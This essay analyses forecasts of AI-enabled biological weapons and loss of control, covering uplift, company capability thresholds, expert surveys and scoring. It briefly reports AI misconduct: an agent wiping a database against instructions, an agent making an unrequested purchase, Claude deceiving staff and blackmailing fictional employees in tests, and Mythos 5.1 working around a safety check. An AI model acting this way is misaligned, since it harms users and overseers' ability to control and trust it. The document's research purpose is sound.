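# Forecasting biological misuse and loss-of-control risks from frontier AI

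## What exactly is being forecast?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers, academic forecasters and independent testers publish predictions about two dangers: that people will use these models to make biological weapons, and that the models will come to act in ways the people responsible for them cannot readily stop. The usual argument is that AI has improved very fast at writing code, with similar gains in biology and other fields, so dangerous abilities should arrive soon as well. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow" the cybersecurity risks already visible, with serious risks from AI autonomy perhaps not far behind.

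Decisions already depend on this claim. Amodei wants governments to require outside testing of the largest models for risks including biological weapons and loss of control, and to have the power to block a release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which deprived honest biologists of a tool. In October 2026, President Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord on AI risks. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, objects that the accord largely lets the companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. Safeguards will come too late if the forecasts are too low, and people will give up useful things for no benefit if they are too high.

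### Biological misuse

Biological misuse means using an AI model to help make, obtain or release a biological weapon. The key measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had, such as the internet. Uplift depends heavily on the user's expertise and resources. A model might supply much of what someone with a science degree but no laboratory experience lacks. A trained virologist needs less help, as does a state programme that can hire virologists.

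Companies build these differences into their rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" to produce known chemical or biological weapons. A second threshold covers novel weapons and assumes the user is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model meets this threshold if it can substitute for a kind of specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. Users backed by top-tier states are considered only in a further threshold, for AI that automates research. OpenAI has a comparable rule about "novice" actors. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes its definition of a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, whereas novices in laboratory studies usually have little or no experience of the work.

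A forecast about individuals therefore tells us little about states. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. Frontier models might speed up those programmes rather than make them possible. Individuals and states also call for different remedies. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a RAND Corporation analysis that sorts attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual to a state nearly as capable as the United States. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state, which is easier to deter.

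The size of the event matters as much as the attacker, and definitions of a catastrophe vary widely. California's law on frontier AI counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The RAND analysts considered only events about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Two forecasts of a "biological catastrophe" may therefore refer to events that differ in size by several orders of magnitude.

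### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily stop them. Published definitions differ on how severe and how long-lasting this must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a multinational expert review, uses a much stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

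Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, noticed that on a literal reading the European version has already come true. They give two examples involving agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A coding agent wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. In both cases people failed to direct the system reliably, but nobody had to struggle to regain control.

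Their answer is to grade events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but people can do it.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The line between the first and second degrees is about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues started with a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. They count only the upper two degrees as loss of control proper. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to put a cost on. Eight of those were bounded and four were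 strict. Two of the 12 ended in an engineered pandemic, so the two risks overlap.

The scheme is rougher than its two-dimensional chart suggests, because the Apollo researchers lacked better data and used the same cost estimate for each scenario's severity and persistence. The chart therefore really has one dimension, with no natural place for an AI system that nobody could switch off but that did little damage. The degrees are still useful, because without them a forecast of "a 20% chance of loss of control by 2030" could refer to anything from an unwanted purchase to the end of humanity.

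### Ability, thresholds and harm

People also confuse three kinds of prediction. One is about when a model will have some ability. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked specialists when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Forecasts like this can be checked by running the test.

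Forecasting when a model will cross a capability threshold means forecasting a company's judgement, which is often based on incomplete evidence. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said in advance that stronger safeguards are needed. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework. The company acted on that uncertainty, although nobody had shown that Astra could do everything in the definition of Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the consequences, which included a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

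Biological thresholds have the same grey area. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had passed the known-weapons threshold but not the novel-weapons one, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced safeguards for both kinds of weapon, although it thought Mythos 5 had crossed only one threshold. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Anyone forecasting a crossing therefore has to predict what the model will be able to do, how the threshold will be worded and how cautiously people will apply it.

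The remaining kind of forecast, presumably the one the public cares about, estimates the probability of actual harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates this from capability and has the company assess whether severe harm could actually occur once its safeguards are in place. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves" in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

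### Why ability does not settle harm

A model's ability leads to disaster only if someone intends harm, has access to a model that will answer and to the physical means, and succeeds. Even then, the damage may be large or small. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that information is only one part of this chain, since someone must still physically make and release something. Panjabi made the same point in October 2026, arguing that having a written protocol for creating a pathogen doesn't mean having a person who can carry it out.

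Some invented round numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that, with a model's help, 100,000 people would be able to do the biological work. Half of them have access to what they need. One in a million of those tries in a given year, and one attempt in five starts an epidemic. Then

$$100{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.000001 \times 0.2 = 0.01,$$

or about a 1% chance per year. If such an epidemic would kill a million people on average, that makes 10,000 expected deaths a year.

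If a better model then gives ten times as many people the ability and nothing else changes, the annual risk rises to about 10%. If better safeguards have meanwhile cut access from one in two to one in forty, the same increase in ability leaves the risk at 0.5%, lower than before the new model came out.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a fuller model of this type for attacks by individuals and very small groups. In one scenario, AI increases the number of people capable of such an attack about elevenfold. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti assumes are less likely to try.

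Multiplying the links like this treats them as independent. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models do so and that the assumption is rarely justified, since a model that is good at one step of a task is probably good at the next. Greater ability might even strengthen intent. The RAND analysts think AI could lower motivational barriers as well as technical ones, if a project that once looked hopeless starts to look feasible. So a forecast that raises ability and holds everything else fixed may be too low as easily as too high.

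The links take different forms for loss of control. Access means the tools and permissions that people give an AI system. Misalignment, a mismatch between what the system pursues and what its developers or users want, replaces human intent, though Stix and colleagues think a malfunction without misalignment could play the same role. Success means getting past human oversight. A long time horizon, the usual measure of how long a task an AI model can complete, is evidence only about the first link.

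### Where the probabilities come from

Most forecasters like to start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Biological terrorism has been very rare, and the AI catastrophes in question have never happened, so there are few past cases to count. Righetti fills some of the gaps with comparable events from other fields. This is sensible, but the forecast then depends heavily on the choice of comparison.

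When the historical record is insufficient, researchers turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining probability estimates from specialists. Jackson and colleagues see it partly as a way to compensate for tests that don't measure what a risk model needs. They also report that few people know both AI and the other relevant field, whether biology or cybersecurity. Some studies add superforecasters, generalists who have made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, but nobody has established how well their skill carries over to such technical questions.

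The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which Williams and colleagues asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median specialist said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test.

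A median is the middle answer in a group. It keeps one very high estimate from pulling up the result, but it also hides the fact that someone gave that estimate. If five experts say 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 2% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the average is about 2.5%, a difference that might well change a decision about an event this bad.

The 1.5% is a conditional forecast, meaning a probability that assumes AI passes the test. It doesn't show how likely AI is to pass, or that passing alone would cause the extra risk. The 0.3% is an overall forecast, so it already includes the cases in which AI passes. Someone who holds both forecasts can therefore give AI at most a 20% chance of passing, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. (A group's median forecasts need not obey this limit exactly.) Once AI passes the test, the conditional forecast is a better guide than the overall one to what that person thinks.

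### Scoring a forecast

The standard way to mark a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$(p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a laboratory trial will find a benefit from AI. If the trial finds one, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. One score is very weak evidence of skill, because good forecasters are sometimes unlucky, but an average over a few hundred questions separates good forecasters from bad ones fairly well.

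Scoring forecasts against outcomes works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, a tenfold disagreement with large consequences for policy. If five years pass without an epidemic, their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0001 and 0.000001. Both are nearly perfect, and a third forecaster who said the risk was exactly zero would score better than either.

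A few years without an event are weak evidence about which forecast was right. If the true annual risk is 1%, the probability of five years without an event is about 95%; if it is 0.1%, the probability is about 99.5%. Someone who initially considered the two figures equally likely should now favour the lower one by only 51 to 49. Reaching odds of twenty to one would take roughly 330 years without an event, assuming the risk stayed constant, but the central argument about AI is that the risk will change.

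Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records. Jackson and colleagues observe that models of AI catastrophe have no such record, and that they are built to prevent the events that would supply one. Forecasters can partly get around this by predicting something that will resolve soon and estimating how the result would change the probability of the rare event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports an attempt in which participants predicted the result of a trial of AI help with laboratory work. The superforecasters were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology experts. Forecasters also judged that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. A new trial could test for that uplift, but the estimate that it would double the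 likelihood of an outbreak would still rest on judgement.

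## What have AI companies predicted, and on what grounds?

AI companies seldom publish probabilities that anyone could check against what happens. Their executives argue in essays and interviews that particular dangers are close, and the companies announce when a new model has reached, or may have reached, one of their own capability thresholds. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the fullest argument, in two essays published five months apart.

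### Amodei's argument

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In January he thought this might be one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. He told readers not to take anything in the essay as a claim of certainty or even likelihood. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reported the timeline as a prediction that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, although Amodei had written only of "a decent chance".

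The essay depends on the premises that AI will keep improving as companies add computing power, as it has for about a decade, and that the gains will be general, so that a model that gets better at code also gets better at biology. Amodei thinks progress may even speed up because AI now does part of the work of building AI.

Amodei worries most about biology. He argues that the motive and the ability to kill many people rarely occur in the same person. Someone who could make a contagious weapon is probably a highly trained biologist with a career to lose, while someone who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the training and discipline. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, used nerve gas there rather than a contagious agent. A model that could guide an average person through a long technical process, correcting mistakes over weeks or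 months, would give the would-be killer the biologist's ability.

In a 2025 model of bioterrorism, Righetti instead assumes that most newly capable people would be less likely to attempt an attack than those who were already capable, so the risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people. If Amodei is right that they would be more likely to try, the risk would grow faster than that number. Too few people have ever attempted such an attack for the historical record to show which assumption is right.

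According to Amodei, sceptics said in 2023 that Google already supplied the necessary information, then retreated to saying that models offered theory but couldn't help with the whole task. He replies that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He does not give the starting likelihood, so the multiple is hard to interpret. Tripling could mean a rise from 20% to 60%, or from 0.1% to 0.3%.

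The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that bad actors may never use the models' help, because a biological attack could take months of patient work, might infect the attacker, and is hard to aim at particular people. He thinks attacks probably won't start as soon as they become widely possible. But over a few years and across millions of people, he sees a serious risk of a major attack that could cause millions of casualties.

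He is less alarmed about loss of control than some others who worry about it. He rejects the argument that training will inevitably make powerful models seek power, because real models have turned out much messier than its proponents assume. He argues more modestly that models pick up strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of those behaviours will be persistent and destructive, and that a sufficiently capable model could then do enormous harm. As evidence, he cites laboratory tests in which Claude deceived Anthropic's staff or blackmailed fictional employees. He admits that tests can mislead, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of them as tests. He calls the probability of misalignment measurable but gives no figure.

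In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Claude Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", and that biological and then autonomy risks might follow. This changed what he asked of governments. In January he had wanted laws that made companies disclose their tests, with stricter rules to come if stronger evidence appeared. In June he wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and asked for binding regulation like that of aircraft. His new evidence was mostly about hacking, but the rules would also cover biological weapons and loss of control. The case for them therefore depends in large part on how well the risks from hacking predict the other two.

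### Do the premises hold?

The scaling laws that Amodei relies on are narrower than the word "exponential" suggests. The best-known version, from a 2020 paper of which he was a co-author, relates a language model's error in predicting text, $L$, to the computing power that goes into training it, $C$:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times the computing power therefore lowers the error by only about 11%. Progress looks exponential over time because companies keep multiplying the computing power and improving their methods. The formula has no term for hacking or biology, so researchers test the model to find out which abilities come with a lower error.

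The premise has nonetheless held up well since June as a prediction of general progress. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model had solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

The gains have reached biology too, but unevenly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model led most of the company's life-science benchmarks, including ones for protein design. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a more open-ended exercise with the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, in which participants had 16 hours to work on a research scenario. Graders estimated that the participants' reports would take 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with Opus 5.5, another Anthropic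 model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at literature review and computation but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

Good answers from a model don't always lead to better work by its users. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model at Amazon on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. People with a little scientific training wrote plans for imaginary attacks. One group had only public tools such as internet search, another had the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model a day later. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They sometimes rated the model-assisted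 instructions as highly as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological threats, and only in written plans.

### From hacking to biology

Cybersecurity is a particularly poor guide to timing. A program that attacks a computer usually works or fails within minutes, so a model can try thousands of variations and its developers can train it on the results. An experiment in a wet lab, where people do physical biological work, may take weeks and cost a lot, and it can fail for reasons that nobody notices. Even measuring a model's biological ability is slow. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers note that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive exercises with human participants. As far as they knew, the company's newest automated test of whether a model can help with novel weapons dated from May 2026,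 more than three months before Mythos 5.1 came out.

It isn't clear that AI models could hack before they could help make biological weapons. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, long before Mythos Preview alarmed security experts. In January 2026, Amodei thought models were approaching, or might have reached, the knowledge needed to make and release a biological weapon from start to finish. Visible harm did come first in cybersecurity, where attackers had by then used AI in large-scale operations, including state-sponsored espionage. Amodei knew of nothing comparable in biology.

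A likely explanation is that many people already break into computers, for money or for governments, and need only a better tool. No comparable group already uses biological weapons. If that is why cybersecurity came first, further scaling alone will not make biology follow, because someone would still have to want to carry out an attack and obtain the materials.

The comparison with cyber risks, however, understates the severity of biological risks. Amodei concedes in a footnote that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage and the worst outcomes are worse. A software company can often send a fix to millions of machines within days, whereas a contagious disease spreads while people are detecting it, developing a vaccine and organising treatment. It can therefore make sense to act on weaker evidence in biology than in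 cybersecurity, even if the biological danger arrives later.

The link between biological misuse and loss of control is weaker still. Loss of control needs no malicious person, so biological misuse is not a stage on the way to it, and the two risks share little beyond their dependence on general ability. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It had not found a model with hostile aims. Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety check in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and in those cases it was trying to finish the user's task.

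### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said

OpenAI's main biological forecast, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), was that its upcoming models would reach the level it calls High, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating biological or chemical threats. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected "some of the successors" of the o3 model to reach that level, but OpenAI gave no exact date.

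This forecast is much narrower than Amodei's, covering the next few models rather than a change in what AI could do across nearly every field. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon and couldn't definitively predict misuse. It considered the need for access to laboratories and sensitive materials a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one.

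Google DeepMind's researchers have been more tentative about timing. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they stressed their uncertainty but found it plausible that AI matching highly skilled people at most intellectual tasks would exist by 2030. The company has its own thresholds, called critical capability levels, and runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off the alert for CBRN weapons, which doesn't necessarily mean that the model had reached the critical level. Gupta and colleagues observe that the large developers all tie decisions to thresholds but define and test them in substantially different ways. A forecast that a model will reach OpenAI's "High" threshold therefore can't simply be applied to Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

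The companies also differ on who should act. OpenAI's 2025 plan keeps the decision to release a model inside the company. An internal advisory group assesses the danger and the safeguards, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees them. Governments appear mainly as partners who help with testing, improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders and build up defences against disease. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) added a promise to give trusted defenders access to advanced biological AI.

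Anthropic wants the law to require more. In the legislative framework it released with Amodei's June essay, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" and proposed that evaluators with no financial interest in a developer review the developer's risk reports and publish any disagreement. A government agency could assign highly rated evaluators at random to stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Anthropic left open whether the agency could block a dangerous release directly or would have to go to court. Until such a law exists, Anthropic, like OpenAI, decides for itself whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds.

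### "We can't rule it out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, a stronger set of safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The safeguards included software that screens prompts and answers for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model.

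Anthropic's policy at the time required the safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had established this for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It later explained that, because of Opus 4's better test results, it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model could help people with basic scientific backgrounds. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but "we can't rule it out".

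OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it gave its ChatGPT agent the High rating for biology as a precaution. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. A month earlier, OpenAI had forecast that its coming models would reach High. The rating matched that forecast but did not confirm that the model could provide such help.

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that safeguards cost $C$, that releasing a dangerous model without them would cost $H$, and that the safeguards work. If $p$ is the probability that the model is dangerous, going without safeguards has an expected cost of $pH$. The company should therefore use them whenever

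$$p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

If the harm would be fifty times as great as the burden of the safeguards, a probability of harm just above 2% is enough to justify them. A company could then reasonably announce that it can't rule out the danger while believing that the model is almost certainly harmless. Anyone who takes the announcement to mean that the model is dangerous mistakes a probability of about 2% for one close to 100%.

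As a partial remedy, Gupta and colleagues recommend setting the criteria for interpreting a test before running it, and keeping preliminary warning signs separate from confirmed findings. Otherwise a company can treat the same ambiguous result as a reason for precaution one month and as a confirmed finding the next.

Anthropic's wording on known weapons has become firmer since 2025. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 5 that "we treat the model as having" this level of ability, which describes how the company will act rather than what the model can do. In September it wrote that it judged Mythos 5.1 to have the ability. That judgement is based on tests, and it could be correct even if nobody has made a weapon.

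It is still unclear whether models have crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not, and Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents in detail, agreed, but he called such decisions "a function of vibes". Scores rise with each model, and the company decides whether they have risen enough, without explaining what score would have changed its mind. The wording of the threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated novel-weapons threshold among the changes since the previous report.

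A model below a threshold can still be harmful. In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the novel-weapons threshold but thought that, without safeguards, it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

### Who gains from a warning?

When a company warns that its models could soon help people make weapons, it also advertises how capable they are. Kahn, who edits AI coverage at *Fortune*, called Amodei's January essay in many ways "a novella-length marketing message" as well as a call to action. He noted that Amodei often credited Claude's "constitution", the document of values that Anthropic uses in training, which helps set the product apart from its rivals. Kahn did not think Amodei was insincere. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the June proposals would draw accusations that Anthropic was using frightening scenarios as a marketing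 ploy, or seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance.

Amodei rejects the idea that AI has a public relations problem. He writes that people worry because the risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them. He is responding to colleagues who would like him to be more cheerful, and his argument does little to persuade a critic who suspects that his warnings are a sales pitch.

Amodei's argument from cost is better. He says the software that blocks help with biological weapons has accounted for close to 5% of the cost of running some Claude models, and he worries that competitors will save money by removing theirs. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover Anthropic but exempt start-ups and other smaller firms. They apply to developers that use more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train a model and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year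 on AI research and development.

These points weaken the charge but don't refute it. A large rival that has done little safety testing would have to spend more than Anthropic to comply with the same rules. Kahn points out that safety work also helps Anthropic sell its models, because most businesses want reliable, controllable AI.

Commercial interest can also push a company to play down a danger. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's near-total biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring risky areas such as virology and toxicology. The decision may well have been right, but it was also convenient for the company. Dramatic claims about future models can attract customers and investors, whereas an alarming finding about a model already on sale can cost money. Vague warnings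 about the future and reassurances about the present therefore deserve the least trust. A specific, costly admission about a current product deserves more weight.

A conflict of interest can weaken a company's warning as evidence. In a hypothetical example, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is close before a company warns that it is. If the company would issue the warning 90% of the time when the danger is close and 10% of the time when it isn't, the chance rises to about 69%. If commercial motives would lead it to warn 60% of the time even when the danger isn't close, the chance rises only to about 27%. If it would issue the same warning whatever the facts, the chance stays at 20%. A self-interested warning can therefore provide no evidence of danger, but the self-interest is not a reason to lower the original estimate.

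Evidence that outsiders can check depends less on anyone's motives. METR, which tests AI models independently, examined Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reports that the results were consistent with its own view that automated AI research posed a low risk. MCNAIR could assess only the evidence on biology that Anthropic had made public.

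## How do forecasters put a number on an AI-enabled epidemic?

A few researchers outside the AI companies have tried to estimate the probability of an AI-enabled epidemic. Some ask specialists how likely the whole event is. Others break the event into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. The main estimates are 0.15% to 0.3% a year, rising to between 1% and 1.5% if AI reaches certain abilities. The individual answers behind these estimates differ by far more than the estimates themselves do.

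### Asking for the whole probability

In July 2025, Williams and colleagues published the largest survey of this kind, with 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters. The specialists included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers from biosecurity think tanks. Of the specialists, about 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates.

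The forecasters considered 13 scenarios, each supposing that AI had shown a particular ability by early 2026. In the scenario where AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a troubleshooting test, the median specialist's estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. Some other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount. The superforecasters' results were similar to the specialists'.

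These figures look small partly because they cover a single year. If the annual probability is $p$ and never changes, the chance of getting through one year without such an epidemic is $1-p$, and the chance of getting through ten is $(1-p)^{10}$. The chance of at least one epidemic in a decade is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^{10}.$$

An annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3% over ten years, and an annual risk of 1.5% to about 14%. Participants forecast the risk only for 2028, so the ten-year figures assume that neither AI nor the defences against it change after that.

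Two answers suggest that the specialists did not distinguish very finely between scenarios, and may have treated them all as about equally bad. The median specialist put the risk at 1.5% for a high score on the test, and at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. With only 46 specialists, the gap may be noise. But the second scenario is surely more alarming, and if the specialists had reasoned closely from each ability to its consequences, they should have given it a much higher figure.

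The influenza scenario also produced the study's most hopeful result. Williams and colleagues asked what would happen if frontier models had to stay closed, so that nobody could download them, and developers had made them harder to trick into giving forbidden answers. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. With all these measures in place, the median specialist's estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to the overall forecast of 0.3%. The measures therefore removed about nine-tenths of the added risk:

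$$\frac{1.25-0.4}{1.25-0.3}\approx 0.89.$$

Over ten years, that is the difference between a 12% and a 4% chance of an epidemic. The reduction depends on the rules covering every frontier model. If a comparable model is free to download, someone who wants dangerous help can use it instead, and prevention then depends mostly on DNA screening.

### What a median hides

In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists answered the same question about 2028, except that an outbreak also counted if it did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the group disagreed widely. A quarter answered 0.005% or less, and another quarter answered 1% or more.

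If the annual risk is constant, 0.005% a year means a one in 2,000 chance of an epidemic over a decade, while 1% a year means nearly one in ten. A health minister who believed the lower figure could reasonably give other spending priority.

The definition of the event may explain some of the spread. The Forecasting Research Institute counted accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, as well as deliberate ones. Someone could therefore give a high estimate because they worried about laboratory safety, even if they thought AI-assisted terrorism was very unlikely. The 0.3% covers both kinds of release, so it does not isolate the risk from AI or from terrorism.

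The later survey also casts some doubt on the 1.5% figure. By the time of that survey, AI had already matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. If the specialists' conditional forecast was a good guide, the new panel should have started near 1.5%, but its median was still 0.3%. The panels had different members, and some on the later one may not have known about the test. An ability may also seem more alarming when a questionnaire isolates it than when people hear about it among other AI news. In that case, the fivefold increase comes partly from how the researchers asked the question.

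The later panel's estimates did vary with how many novices succeeded in a hypothetical laboratory trial of whether AI helped them. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the novices completed the core tasks, and 1.3% if half of them did. The estimated risk therefore rose roughly fourfold when the novices' success rate rose tenfold, which makes sense if most people who gain the ability would never use it to cause harm.

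The panel's estimates also moved much closer together after its members saw one another's forecasts and the results of a real trial. Some of that convergence presumably came from learning, but some may have come from discomfort at being far from everyone else. The estimates alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

### The 2022 tournament

Specialists and superforecasters disagreed much more sharply in an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and worked in teams, trying to persuade one another with written arguments. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median biorisk expert saw about a 1% chance that a natural or engineered pathogen would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.012%, more than 80 times lower. Both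 groups considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

The two groups' estimates were much closer for particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with these. The experts may also have been thinking of routes that the questions left out. The groups may have agreed more in the 2025 survey because it asked about a smaller event in a single year.

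Very few people produced the experts' 1%. The organisers classed 14 participants as biorisk experts, including eight graduate students, and only seven of the 14 completed the final survey. Some had come to the tournament through organisations that work on existential risk, so Williams thought they were probably more worried than their field as a whole. Participants also didn't debate the extinction questions about pathogens. The organisers were concerned that written arguments could give someone dangerous ideas, so they left these questions out of the main tournament and asked only for numbers in separate surveys.

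When participants did debate biological weapons, they could not agree on which events to count in the base rate. It could include only confirmed, successful attacks, or also attempts, suspected attacks and cases in which someone would have used a weapon if they could have got one. Most participants chose the strict definition, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions. Few people would accept zero as a forecast, so forecasts above zero relied almost entirely on judgement. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the 2025 survey, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

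### Building the number from parts

Forecasters can estimate the parts of a probability instead of guessing the whole. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) has a simple example that predates the concern about AI. It starts with a report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which suggested that research on potentially pandemic pathogens in the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of accidentally causing a global pandemic. Gryphon also judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents, which doubles the figure. If a quarter of the world's relevant research takes place in the United States, the worldwide risk is four times that, or 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

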